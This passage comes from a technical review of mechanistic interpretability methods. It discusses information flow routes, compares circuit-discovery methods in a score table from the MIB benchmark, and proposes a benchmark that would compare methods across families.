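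A companion score, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under f itself. It is higher for circuits that do the task better, and it can exceed 1. Attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 3.20 on the name task in Gemma-2, so on average its circuits favored the right name about three times as strongly as the model did. Such circuits might be useful for improving performance, but they describe the model poorly.

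### Information flow routes

One of the methods in this track needs no interventions. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the model's final state and work backwards. Every state y is a sum of vectors that arrive from earlier parts, and they score each vector z_j by how close it is to the sum:

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\max(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0)}{\sum_k \max(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_k - y\rVert_1,\ 0)}.$$

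The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method keeps the connections that score above a threshold, then repeats this step for the states those connections come from.

Ferrando and Voita's method requires no source inputs and only one run of the model. On 50 examples of the name task, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. But a vector's size is an unreliable guide to whether the model uses it, as it was for principal components. Suppose the vectors (50, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (50, 1), and the output depends only on the second entry. The second vector determines the answer, yet its importance is 1/51, or about 0.02. The method would drop it at the threshold of 0.03 that Ferrando and Voita used on this task.

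The routes also contain general-purpose heads, such as those that attend to the previous word. Ferrando and Voita removed these heads by subtracting the routes for a contrasting prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024) likewise found that the method tends to return larger and more generic circuits than path patching.

### Where the circuit rankings disagree

The table compares seven ways of ranking connections. The first column of scores gives the AUROC for separating true connections from false ones in the network with a known circuit, so higher is better. The other score columns give CMD, for which lower is better.

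| Method | Known circuit | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested | not tested |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, along inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients, along activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
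| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not tested | not tested |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients along inputs, which averages gradients as the input changes gradually, is best overall. Information flow routes usually beat random choice but did worse than random in three of eleven combinations of model and task: the name task in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and the hard science questions in Llama-3.1.

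Generic heads may explain part of this. The benchmark fills in the values of connections left out of the circuit from a similar prompt, so a connection that carries the same information in both prompts doesn't need to be included, and including it uses up space in the circuit.

Surprisingly, exact patching scored 0.28 on the known circuit, below random choice, even though it measures the effect of every connection directly. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They gave it fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. They add that the learned mask considers many connections at once but still isn't the best method.

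Neither explanation fully accounts for a score of 0.28. Having too few examples should push the ranking towards chance, but this ranking is worse than chance, and reversing it would raise the score to 0.72. Something systematic put true connections near the bottom. ACDC also used exact patches and was among the best methods on 16 known circuits in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, so the 0.28 score is not a good reason to distrust exact patching in general.

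The known-circuit column is also noisy. Random rankings should score 0.5 on average, but the three that Mueller and colleagues tried averaged 0.44. Because the column covers only one network, the gap between 0.71 and 0.81 may be due to chance.

The column is still a useful check on the others, because its score involves no ablation. On the language models, attribution patching did much better with values from source inputs than with mean values (0.03 against 0.29 for names in GPT-2 small). Mueller and colleagues expected this, since their evaluation also uses values from source inputs. On the known circuit, mean values did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). As with DAS, part of the advantage on the language models seems to come from searching under the same conditions as the test.

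Three teams submitted eight circuit methods to the shared task. One team recalculated its scores on resampled training data and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign. Its method matched or slightly beat the earlier methods on several tasks but did worse on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.13 for integrated gradients along activations. Another team did best on the performance ratio by averaging several methods, but Arad and colleagues see no clear winner overall.

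The scores also need testing. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses InterpBench's known circuits to test whether the worse of two circuits of the same size can get a better score.

### A comparison across families

None of these benchmarks compares information measures, dynamical analysis and interventions on the same networks. MIB and RAVEL include neither mutual-information measures nor fixed-point analysis. Hintze and Adami compared relay information with knockouts on the composite digit network, but they used the knockouts to check their measure, not as a competing method. The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark compares fitted dynamical models with one another. There is therefore no common score for ranking M-information flow, a line attractor and a DAS direction.

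Researchers could reasonably start with a recurrent network trained to keep a running total in a known direction. They could apply each method to the same recordings and measure how close the units or directions it identifies are to the known direction. They could also add a second stored total that doesn't affect the output, to test which methods wrongly identify it as the one the network uses.
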